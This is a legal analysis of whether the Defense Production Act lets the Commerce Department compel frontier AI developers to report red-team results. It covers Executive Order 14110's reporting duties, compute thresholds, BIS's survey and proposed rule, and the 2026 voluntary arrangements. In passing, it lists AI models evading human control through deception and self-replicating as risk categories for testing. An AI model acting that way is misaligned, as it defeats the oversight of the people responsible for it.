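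### When a company does not answer

BIS seems to enforce its surveys mostly through correspondence. It does not treat a response as complete until its staff have certified it, and it tells companies to expect comments and required changes after their first attempt, with more time to make them. It also encourages companies to send an unfinished response as the deadline approaches, to create a record of their effort. In the telecommunications questionnaire, BIS warned repeatedly that it would return any form with blank answers.

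Companies that ignore this correspondence can face a subpoena, a court order or a criminal penalty. BIS's 2015 rule set out these measures but did not name any company that had faced them. One public commenter on the rule believed that the government had seized equipment from telecommunications companies in 2011. BIS replied that it does not seize property under the DPA in connection with criminal charges.

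BIS does not seem to expect every company to answer its surveys. To estimate their cost in 2025, it assumed that 75 percent of recipients, or 21,000 out of 28,000, would respond. This is an assumption, not a measured rate. Four employees could not take the other 7,000 companies to court, though some of those companies might be exempt or out of business.

That should give a frontier AI developer little comfort. BIS can do without one small firm's answer in a survey of several thousand machine shops. But if it surveyed a dozen AI developers and the largest refused to answer, the study would be clearly incomplete, and officials would have a strong reason to issue a subpoena.

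A company could face a heavier penalty for a misleading answer than for refusing to answer. The telecommunications form required a company official to certify that the answers were complete and correct to the best of that person's knowledge. It cited a separate federal law that makes it a crime to willfully make a false statement to a government agency. That crime generally carries up to five years in prison, compared with one year for willfully ignoring a survey. A developer that disclosed its successful safety tests and concealed the failures would risk the longer sentence.

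Enforcement during the Korean War is only a partial guide, because officials were then policing price and wage controls. An inspector who examined a shop's books for overcharging was checking compliance with a rule that already applied to the shop. BIS has no comparable AI safety rule to enforce under the DPA. Court decisions from that period could therefore support the general power to demand records, but they would not settle whether a study of the industrial base can include a company's safety findings.

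The long record of cooperation also leaves open whether BIS has the authority to compel answers. For most companies, answering a survey takes about 11 hours of staff time, which is far less expensive than hiring lawyers to fight it. Their compliance shows that they found the questions tolerable, but it is little evidence of whether they thought BIS had the right to ask them. A developer facing a demand for its most sensitive test results would have much more at stake, and so more reason to make BIS prove its authority in court.

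## What AI developers were told to report from 2023 onward

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order) required the Commerce Secretary to use the DPA to demand regular reports from the companies building the largest AI models and the owners of the largest computing clusters, two groups that overlap. None of the voluntary arrangements that followed in 2026 is known to rely on the DPA.

### Who had to report, and on what

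President Biden's stated purpose for Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register, was to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" in accordance with the DPA. "Availability" fits the DPA's usual focus on supply, but "safe" and "reliable" extend that focus to the quality of the product.

Companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models had to report, so the duty could begin before a model existed. To meet the full definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would.

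The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, so a chatbot's refusal to discuss chemical weapons did not exempt its developer from the duty.

Developers had to report on:

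- their current and planned work on training these models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the models' results in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet its safety objectives.

The order covered both ownership and possession of the weights because they can differ. For example, a developer may own a model whose weights are stored on a cloud company's computers.

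The duty to report computing clusters was wider in that it covered individuals and other organizations as well as companies. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power. Industrial surveys ordinarily collect this kind of information, such as the number of furnaces a steelmaker has. A cluster owner that did not develop models had no test results to report.

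Section 4.2 also called for reports on foreign customers who used American cloud services to train large models, but this part had a different legal basis. In a message to Congress printed as *House Document 118-75*, President Biden tied it to a declared national emergency over malicious cyber activity. A court ruling against using Section 705 for AI would therefore not necessarily have affected the cloud provisions.

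### Red-team results before and after the NIST guidance

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, 270 days to establish guidelines for red-teaming. That deadline fell in late July 2024, about six months after developers were due to start reporting. The order therefore described the red-team results to be reported differently for the periods before and after NIST issued its guidelines.

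Until NIST issued guidance on red-team testing, a company had to report the results of any such testing it "has conducted" on four subjects. The first was whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The second was whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The third was its use of software or tools to influence "real or virtual events", a phrase broad enough to include operating a website or a laboratory robot. The fourth was whether it could self-replicate or propagate, for example by copying itself onto other computers.

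Once the guidance existed, developers would instead report performance in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". The list of four subjects would no longer apply, which could have widened or narrowed the duty. The order's definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs, which were not among the four subjects but might have become "relevant" under the guidance. But a developer that used its own methods could have argued that its tests were not based on NIST's guidance and that it had nothing to report.

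The later wording also lacked the phrase about tests the company "has conducted". Section 4.2 does not expressly require a company to run tests, although the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, described it as imposing "testing and reporting requirements". Whether the government could have demanded a test is a separate legal question.

### The computing thresholds

The order told the Commerce Secretary to define which models and computing clusters were subject to reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. In the meantime, it set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A developer knows roughly how many operations training will take before there is a model to red-team.

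The usual estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would cross the threshold:

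6 × 10^12 × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, would not:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The smaller model would need about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. It could still be more dangerous than the larger one if its developer had better data or training methods. Computation is therefore only a rough guide to risk, but a company can calculate it before training begins.

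The result also depends on how the company counts operations. Chips often combine a multiplication and an addition in a single step, and a developer that counted each combined step as one operation would halve its total. The trillion-parameter model would then appear to fall below the threshold, at 6 × 10^25 operations. BIS's proposed rule would prevent this by counting the combined step as two operations.

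For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. By the same estimate, a model with 5 billion parameters would reach it after about 3.3 trillion tokens. But that model would not have "tens of billions" of parameters, and its training data might not be "broad", so it might not meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The order did not explain how the lower threshold and the definition fit together.

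To be reportable, a computing cluster had to have a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training. If each chip could perform 10^15 operations per second, the cluster would need 100,000 chips. At full speed, it could reach the reporting threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs more slowly, and at 40 percent of full speed this would take about a month.

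### The January 2024 survey

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

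Very little is publicly known about the answers, partly because BIS treats survey responses as confidential. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers by September 2024. This does not establish how complete the responses were or whether the companies accepted that BIS had the authority to ask.

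The survey may have produced few red-team results. BIS wrote in its September proposal that the order's computing threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If the survey used the same threshold, a developer might have had training plans and security measures to describe but no finished model large enough to report on. BIS may also have asked about smaller models, and would then have learned more.

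Any results it did receive would have been hard to compare. When the survey began, Boak reported that companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. One developer might have had biologists question its model for weeks while another ran a few hundred automated prompts, and both could have reported testing for biological risk.

Boak also quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, who said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That aim goes beyond assessing what the defense industry can supply. A company challenging the survey would probably have quoted the interview, although one adviser's remarks do not determine the survey's legal basis.

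### The proposed reporting rule

BIS published its proposed rule in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, and gave the public until October 11 to comment. The rule would have added a section on AI to Part 702, the existing regulations for industry surveys.

A company would have had to email BIS if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. These notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 calendar days. The company would have had 14 days to correct any answer BIS found incomplete. It would have had seven days to answer any clarifying questions, though it could have asked for more time.

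A developer planning to start training a trillion-parameter model in September would have had to notify BIS by April 15. If BIS's questions arrived on May 1, the answers would have been due on May 31. If BIS returned them as incomplete on June 10, the corrections would have been due on June 24, three weeks before the next quarterly notice. A company that stopped this work would still have had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

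The rule would not have required a developer to wait for BIS before releasing a model, so it was less coercive than a licensing system. It also could not guarantee what Buchanan had described, that the government would know a system was safe before the public could use it. If a developer finished its red-team tests in late April and released the model in May, BIS might not have seen the results until the summer.

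The proposed rule differed from the 2023 order in several ways:

| Subject | 2023 order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links over 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links over 300 gigabits per second |
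| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly notices, followed by questions |
| Red-team results | Results based on NIST guidance; until then, tests on four subjects | Results of "relevant" tests, without reference to NIST guidance |
| Other safety information | Not listed | Included |

The order's threshold applied to a model, but the rule's applied to a "training run", which left some doubt about models trained in stages. BIS defined training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers help shape its behavior. But it did not say whether a company had to add separate runs together. A developer that trained one model in two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations each would have exceeded the order's threshold, but might have argued that neither run exceeded the rule's.

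The last row of the table matters most for the scope of the government's power. BIS said that Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order required companies to report on four topics, but the order lists only three. The fourth was "other information" about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that "present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS also reserved the right to ask about subjects outside these four.

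BIS did not necessarily need the order to authorize each question, because it already had the power to conduct surveys under Executive Order 13603. Section 705 poses a harder problem because it requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they make a demand. A topic as broad as national security concerns gives a company little idea of what officials might ask next. BIS could have reduced that problem by stating a narrower purpose in each set of questions.

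The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centers, but it expected only "well-resourced technology companies" to exceed the thresholds.

BIS estimated that the new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies had to report, the most BIS expected, each would spend about 333 hours, roughly 30 times what BIS expects an ordinary survey to take. That is still little time for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so developers had more reason to worry about what the reports would contain than about how long they would take to write.

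### BIS's defense rationale

BIS linked its questions to decisions the government might have to make about the defense industry. It wanted to know how many US companies were developing these models or had the hardware to do so, which would help officials decide whether to stimulate development. This is a conventional use of an industrial survey. If officials found a shortage, they could consider financing production under Title III, as the government has for other industries.

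BIS gave a separate reason for asking about cybersecurity. It said officials needed to know which models could withstand an attack, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model inside a weapon or an intelligence system. This reason is also fairly directly connected to defense production and resembles the concern about compromised equipment behind the 2011 telecommunications survey.

BIS argues that red-team results would help it prepare for enemy use of the models. This is plausible for tests of cyberattack capabilities, since defense contractors make and use tools to defend against such attacks. For example, if a test showed that a new model could find flaws in the software that runs power stations, the government might pay for better defensive tools. The argument is harder to apply to a self-replication experiment, unless the experiment also reveals something about the security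 or reliability of military systems.

BIS supported its point about foreign competitors by citing a finding in the DPA that US industry's international competitiveness affects its ability to support national defense. That finding helps explain why the government would study the AI industry, but it does much less to explain why the government would need a particular company's attack prompts.

The press release announcing the proposed rule described the program in two ways. Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, said the rule would build on the bureau's "long history" of defense industrial base surveys. The release also called the information vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", although the rule contained no such standards. Critics who called the rule regulation under another name could cite the release's statement about standards.

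### The revocation and the unfinished rule

The January 20, 2025 revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. That order also rescinded many other Biden-era actions. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

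BIS never issued a final version of its rule. It had only about three months between the end of the comment period and the change of administration. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024.

The program was probably much easier to end because BIS had not completed the rule. A final rule would have put the reporting duty in the Code of Federal Regulations, and revoking the order would not by itself have removed it. BIS would normally have had to repeal the regulation, although the new administration could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime.

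The revocation ended the President's instruction to collect AI reports, but BIS kept its general survey power under Executive Order 13603. Commerce could therefore try to survey AI developers again without a new executive order on AI, though the President's policy has been the main obstacle since January 2025.

### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

That policy changed in 2026. CIO Dive attributed the "about-face" to the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, which led the White House to consider a new role for the government in evaluating AI.

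The administration began with agreements. On May 5, 2026, it announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, would receive access to several leading developers' new models before release, according to the consulting firm EY. NIST had already made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not include every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

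Executive Order 14409 of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added the voluntary 30-day review, which takes place before a developer releases a "covered frontier model" to other trusted partners. CIO Dive reported that officials had considered a review of up to 90 days, but that technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought that was too long.

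Biden's 2023 order asked developers for their own test results, whereas Trump's June order lets officials run tests themselves. The National Security Agency's director decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities instead of a published computing threshold. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen might therefore fall outside the framework. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers that take part may still be asked about their own red-team results.

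The order never mentions the DPA. President Trump signed it under his general authority from the Constitution and the laws of the United States, and according to an article on Just Security, an online law and policy journal, it invokes no existing statutory authority. Because the order issues an invitation, it does not need the kind of legal basis that a compulsory demand would.

The order also does not give up the government's power under the DPA. One clause provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting, but the clause does not mention reporting. Another preserves federal departments' existing legal authority. Commerce's lawyers could therefore argue that the order left Section 705 untouched.

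The framework was due by August 1. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute, says the administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August without publishing it, and calls it voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner wrote that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. They also cannot rule out that the unpublished text refers to the DPA, although a truly voluntary framework would not need to.

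That summer the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it relied on export controls rather than the DPA. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog examined how well those rules fit AI models and discussed other authorities the government might have used. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology, so this episode is little help in judging whether the government can use Section 705 to obtain a company's test results. The Pentagon's threat in February to use the DPA against Anthropic is also little help, because it probably concerned Title I.

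On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee oversee the work.

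The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him calling it "almost like a constitution, in a way". He also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. According to Mascellino, the auditors report to the company's own board committee, and nothing in that account suggests that the accord relies on the DPA.

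The companies have since agreed, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

These audits could matter in a later dispute over Section 705. If the companies keep their promises, each will soon have an outsider's written assessment of its safety controls. The accord does not give the government a copy, so officials could not easily find the same information at another agency. Because Section 705 applies to "any person", a future administration might demand the audit report from the developer or the auditor without having to ask for a new test.

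## Whether frontier AI falls within "national defense"

Because the act's main powers all depend on "national defense", a demand for red-team results needs a link between those results and that term.

Whether AI matters to national defense is really two questions, though much of the dispute treats it as one. The first is whether AI developers, as an industry, are relevant to national defense, and the second is whether a particular finding about a model is. A company that builds trucks for the Army and for the public clearly belongs to the defense industry. Its records of engine failures help show whether the Army's trucks will run, but its records of whether dealers charge women more for loans do not. Conversely, if a pesticide maker with no military customers discovered that terrorists could easily turn one of its products into a nerve agent, that finding would matter to national defense.

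### The definition and how it grew

The act defines national defense in two sentences. The first covers military and energy production and construction, aid to foreign militaries and foreign critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". The second adds the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, as well as emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law.

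The 1950 definition was mostly a list of agencies and ended with a program of military aid to allies. Congress rewrote it in June 1953 and then kept adding subjects. The dates below come from the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Definitions* and from Levin.

| Subject | When it entered the definition |
|---|---|
| Armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission | 1950 |
| Construction, stockpiling, military aid to any foreign nation | 1953 |
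| Space | 1970 |
| Energy of all kinds | By 1992 |
| Emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act | 1994 |
| Critical infrastructure protection and restoration | 2003 |
| Homeland security; critical infrastructure aid to foreign nations | 2009 |

The definition of "national defense" probably widened from atomic energy to all energy when Congress rewrote it in 1992. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow 2025, a Hudson Institute memo) and *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025, a Mercatus Center brief) both say that Congress added energy in 1980, but the amendment notes list no change to the definition that year. Congress did designate energy a "strategic and critical material" in 1980, but in another section. Schadlow also says that President Obama's 2012 executive order expanded the definition further. That order only repeats the words Congress had adopted in 2009, and a President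 cannot expand a statutory definition by order.

The 2003 and 2009 amendments matter most for AI. The law that added critical infrastructure in December 2003 also confirmed the government's power to conduct industry studies under Section 705. A company therefore cannot easily argue that Congress had only weapons factories in mind when it wrote the sentence on studies. Critical infrastructure means physical or "cyber-based" systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact on national security". For this purpose, national security includes economic security and public health or safety.

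"Homeland security" is narrower than it sounds, because the act's four examples all concern terrorist attacks in the United States: preventing them, reducing the country's vulnerability to them, limiting their damage and recovering from them. A foreign government's attack on the power grid fits better under "critical infrastructure."

In 2009 Congress redefined "critical technology" to include any technology the President designates as essential to the national defense. The earlier definition mentioned "emerging or dual use technology". A President could therefore designate frontier AI. The designation would not change the meaning of "national defense", but it would give a court a specific finding to review instead of a general assertion.

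The phrase "any directly related activity" is narrower than it first appears. The 1950 definition covered agencies indirectly concerned with defense, but the present one requires a direct relation. The phrase also comes at the end of the definition's first sentence, before the words on critical infrastructure. On a strict reading, it therefore does not extend to infrastructure, and an activity must itself protect infrastructure to qualify on that ground, not merely relate to protecting it. A court might not read the definition that strictly, but a company could reasonably make the argument.

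The remaining parts of the definition add little to the government's case. Managing a stockpile does not require red-team results, and a developer does not become part of the space program because an engineer uses its chatbot to design a satellite. The DPA covers emergency preparedness activities only if an agency conducts them under Title VI of the Stafford Act, and BIS does not conduct its industry surveys under that title. The surveys therefore fall outside this part of the definition even though, as Mehra notes, the Stafford Act covers accidental and "man-caused" events as well as natural disasters, and its list of preparations includes monitoring for the dangers of special weapons.

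### The case for including frontier AI

BIS argued in 2024 that defense manufacturers would come to need these models, and events in 2026 have made that easier to believe. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, an Associated Press account (Grantham-Philips, 2026), describes a Defense Department prepared to use the act to make a commercial AI developer meet its demands. The threat suggests that the department could not easily do without the developer's product. It may have been partly a bargaining tactic, and it concerned one company's models, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that commercial AI has nothing to do with defense.

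Evidence of what the models can do has also improved. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos helped change the Trump administration's policy, and the voluntary review the administration set up in June 2026 selects models by their cyber capabilities. This helps the government's case because the administration had revoked Biden's order and had no wish to defend his reading of the DPA. The evidence supports treating hacking ability as a security matter, but it doesn't show that every safety test is one.

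Terrorism also links frontier AI to national defense. Congress stated in the act's declaration of policy that the government should use its DPA powers to "reduce the vulnerability of the United States to terrorist attacks". Whether a model's safeguards would stop a terrorist bears on that vulnerability, regardless of who the developer's customers are. The Government Accountability Office's exercise cast doubt on whether they would.

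Some supporters of the DPA take a much broader view, summed up by the title of an essay in the policy journal American Affairs, *Economic Security Is National Security*. If that is right, AI developers fall within national defense simply because so much of the economy depends on them. This is a reasonable policy position but a poor reading of the statute, where "national economic security" appears only in the definition of critical infrastructure, as part of the test of how serious the loss of a system would have to be.

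A more careful version of this argument treats the models themselves as critical infrastructure. Hospitals, banks and utilities could come to rely on a few models so heavily that a failure would be debilitating. For now, it is easier to show that a model could damage critical infrastructure than that it is critical infrastructure. If a popular chatbot failed for an afternoon, many offices would lose work, but the electricity supply would continue. The government would need evidence that specific vital services could not run without a particular model.

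### The case against

Mehra makes the fullest case that the 2023 order exceeded the DPA. She argues that Congress gave "national defense" a specific meaning and that Presidents have historically used the DPA to secure tangible goods in a crisis. In her view, AI does not fit that pattern because it is not scarce. She notes that the AI market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order.

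The scarcity argument is weak against Section 705. A shortage may justify putting one customer ahead of another or subsidizing a new plant, but officials often survey an industry to find out whether a shortage is coming. Mehra's objection that AI risks are speculative is weak for a similar reason. In the act's findings, Congress called for "preparedness programs" to respond to domestic emergencies and international threats, and preparing for a threat requires acting before an attack. The emphasis on tangible goods is also hard to reconcile with a definition that expressly includes cyber-based systems.

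She is more persuasive about purpose. The 2023 order's general statements of purpose listed fraud, bias, disinformation and lost jobs as concerns, none of which appears in the definition of national defense. The reporting section concentrated on dangers such as biological weapons and software attacks, but even that section sought safe and reliable AI "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". The word "including" implies that the drafters had other uses in mind, and a company's lawyers would certainly point this out.

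The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, disputed the factual basis of the order. Its *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, written during the Biden administration, argued that AI had "not been proven as of yet to be vital to the national defense". It noted that a $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad was unclaimed, and reasoned that such models must be a long way from designing weapons of mass destruction. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which weakens that argument. But NTU was right that officials should have to show the connection to defense rather than assume it.

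Other critics object to the definition itself. R Street, a free-market research group, says the definition's ambiguity gives the President "almost limitless opportunity" to invoke the act, and Grabow makes a similar complaint. Both want less presidential power, but their criticism could help the government in court, because a definition that broad would probably cover AI.

A company would do better to argue that a court should reject any reading that makes the definition cover everything. Farmers feed soldiers and schools train future engineers, so almost any business has some connection to defense. If a possible effect on a defense contractor were enough, the word "directly" would have no purpose.

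This is the best argument against the government, but it does not justify excluding a whole industry. A court could give effect to the word "directly" by applying it to each kind of finding and asking whether the finding could help officials make a decision about one of the programs in the definition, without a long chain of further assumptions. That test would be more useful than counting the companies between the developer and the military, since an alloy may pass through five suppliers and still end up in a missile. Mehra proposes a similar test, which would require a concrete "nexus" between a demand and national defense capabilities. She borrows the idea from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a connection between an executive order on procurement and the purposes of the procurement statute.

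Her own conclusions show that such a test would not exclude AI. She thinks courts would probably defer to a President who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She also says the government could lawfully require developers to evaluate their models' ability to counter cyberattacks on defense networks. If the order's most thorough critic accepts this much, the main disagreement is about which safety findings fall within "national defense."

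### What past uses of the act prove

Supporters of AI reporting can point to a long record of presidents stretching the term "national defense". The best-documented example is energy. In 1974 the government used the act to give the Trans-Alaska Pipeline priority access to materials, although critics said this forced suppliers to sell. Congress responded in December 1975 by adding a power to prioritize contracts that maximize domestic energy supplies, and later widened the definition of "national defense".

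Later Presidents relied on this connection for different energy policies. The Obama administration used the act to support biofuels for the Navy. According to Schadlow, Senator John McCain called this an "alarming departure from the traditional use of this authority". President Biden used the act in 2022 to expand production of solar panels, transformers and other grid equipment. In March 2025 President Trump rescinded findings that green energy materials were essential to national defense, and the White House called Biden's use of the act an abuse of power.

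The Trump administration then made broad energy findings of its own. Burr's law-firm summary, *Unleashing the Defense Production Act to Boost Domestic Energy*, quotes a determination that grid infrastructure, including the transformers Biden had also covered, is "essential" to national defense. In June 2026 Trump invoked the act to keep coal plants running (Vergano, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to keep U.S. coal plants running*, 2026). The Department of Energy offered up to $500 million for 13 plants and new export facilities (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity*). In September, Trump also let the Interior Department use some of the act's energy powers independently (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, 2026).

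Presidents have also used the Act for food, which is further from its text. In 2020 President Trump designated meat-processing plants as critical infrastructure and directed them to stay open during the pandemic. In 2022, after contamination closed a major infant formula plant, President Biden required suppliers to put formula makers ahead of other customers. Mehra considers both actions unlawful, because each shortage affected one part of the food industry and consumers had substitutes. Nicastro's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Mission Critical* (2024), describes the formula case more neutrally, as relief for a commercial shortage of goods that officials judged important.

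This history shows that administrations of both parties read "national defense" broadly, and a court would probably take notice. But a President's finding that a product is "essential" to national defense can depend heavily on the President's other policies. The finding on solar panels changed with the administration between 2022 and 2025, although the panels had not lost their military value.

These uses also gave few companies a reason to sue. A coal plant is unlikely to challenge the legal basis of its own subsidy, and formula makers benefited from getting their ingredients first. Past uses may therefore have gone unchallenged because companies profited from them, rather than because everyone agreed they were lawful. A company facing a red-team demand, by contrast, gives up sensitive information and gets nothing obvious in return.

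Congress's reaction is better evidence. Congress amended the statute to approve the energy uses, and it funded pandemic uses, including $10 billion in 2021 for medical supplies under the DPA. It has done nothing comparable for AI safety reporting. Even clean energy, which critics often cite as the worst abuse, has support in the act's findings, as Farber (2026) notes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* The findings say that domestic energy supplies should rely more on renewable sources, and they name solar and wind power.

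Infant formula is therefore the closest precedent for a commercial AI model with no military use, since both are consumer products that the definition does not mention. It is also one of the weakest, because its link to the definition is so thin. The munitions industry is at the other end of the range, since a munitions shortage concerns national defense even under a narrow definition. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June 2026 memorandum to the Defense Secretary in which Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense". The government's case for AI will be strongest where it also involves a specific danger to a specific defense program.

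### Models with and without a government customer

Selling a model to the Pentagon for military work falls within "national defense" on any reasonable reading of the term. The act defines a defense contractor as anyone with a federal contract to supply materials, critical technology or services for the national defense. Officials could ask the developer how often the model gives wrong answers in that work and whether an enemy could manipulate it.

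The government could probably also ask about tests on the public version if it shares an underlying model with the military version, because a trick that makes the consumer chatbot ignore its instructions may also work on the military one. But the contract does not make every company record relevant. For example, the Pentagon's purchase would not make a test of the public version's mortgage advice defense information.

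The case of a developer with no government customer is harder. Its lawyers could start with the technical argument that it falls outside the "domestic industrial base". The act defines that base by reference to "domestic sources", and it defines a domestic source partly by the work a business must do "under a contract with the United States". A company with no such contract might say it is not a domestic source.

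This argument should fail. The definition also covers sources that could reasonably be expected to meet defense needs, and those words would mean little if a company needed a contract first. The sentence on industry studies also refers to the "United States industrial base", which is not the term the act defines. Frontier models are general-purpose products that a defense contractor could license next month to write software or analyze images. A developer of these models is probably part of the industrial base even if it has never dealt with the government.

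A developer that refuses military work on principle has a somewhat better argument, since nobody would expect it to volunteer. But the expectation could reasonably depend on what the company can supply, and the DPA exists partly because some companies will not put defense orders first. A specialized developer has the best claim to fall outside "national defense." If its model only composes music, officials would struggle to explain what defense need the model might meet, however much computing power went into it.

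### Four kinds of test result

A test of whether a model can attack computer networks has the clearest connection to national defense. If the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations, the result bears directly on critical infrastructure protection. This is true even if the developer has no defense contract, because the attacker could be any customer or anyone who steals the model. The 2011 telecommunications survey, which covered hidden functions in network equipment, is a useful precedent, and Mehra's concession on security vulnerabilities also supports this connection. The capability does have to be serious, because a test showing that a model can guess the password to a practice website would provide little information about any vital system.

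A biological-weapons test also falls within national defense, but under the homeland security part of the definition, which the act describes as efforts to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorism. The 2023 order's concern with non-state actors closely matches that description. Reducing vulnerability means acting before an attack, so the test qualifies even if no terrorist has yet built a weapon with AI's help.

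The purpose limit in Section 705 makes it harder for the government to demand the biological test result. BIS would still have to connect the result to a task under the act, such as deciding whether the country needs more capacity to make vaccines or protective equipment. That connection is plausible, but a test of a military model's reliability doesn't require this extra step.

A hiring-bias test ordinarily falls outside national defense. A model that rejects qualified applicants because of their race may cause serious harm and break other laws, but the act's definition of national defense does not mention employment discrimination. An official could argue for an indirect link, since biased software might deprive a shipyard of welders and the act's statement of policy lists skilled labor among the things that defense agencies should assess. If shipyards were using the model to screen welders,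 BIS might reasonably ask them about it in a workforce survey. That would not justify asking a developer for every bias test it had run on a general-purpose chatbot.

The child-safety test is the most uncomfortable case because the harm can be grave. If a developer finds that its chatbot encourages some teenagers to hurt themselves, the government has good reason to want that information, but the DPA is the wrong way to get it. The act's phrase "public health or safety" describes what would happen if the country lost a vital system. It does not bring every threat to public safety within national defense, though officials might be tempted to rely on it. A proposal to add public health to the definition suggests that some of the act's supporters doubt it is already covered.

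One red-team report may contain all four kinds of result. If BIS demanded the whole report, a developer could fairly offer the sections on network attacks and biological weapons and object to the rest. BIS could avoid much of that dispute by asking for those sections by name.

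## Whether regular safety reporting is an industry study or a form of regulation

A test of whether a model can attack power stations concerns national defense, but that alone does not entitle BIS to the result. Section 705 lets officials study an industry, and critics of the 2023 order argued that the Biden administration wanted to supervise AI developers rather than study the industry.

### How a study differs from regulation

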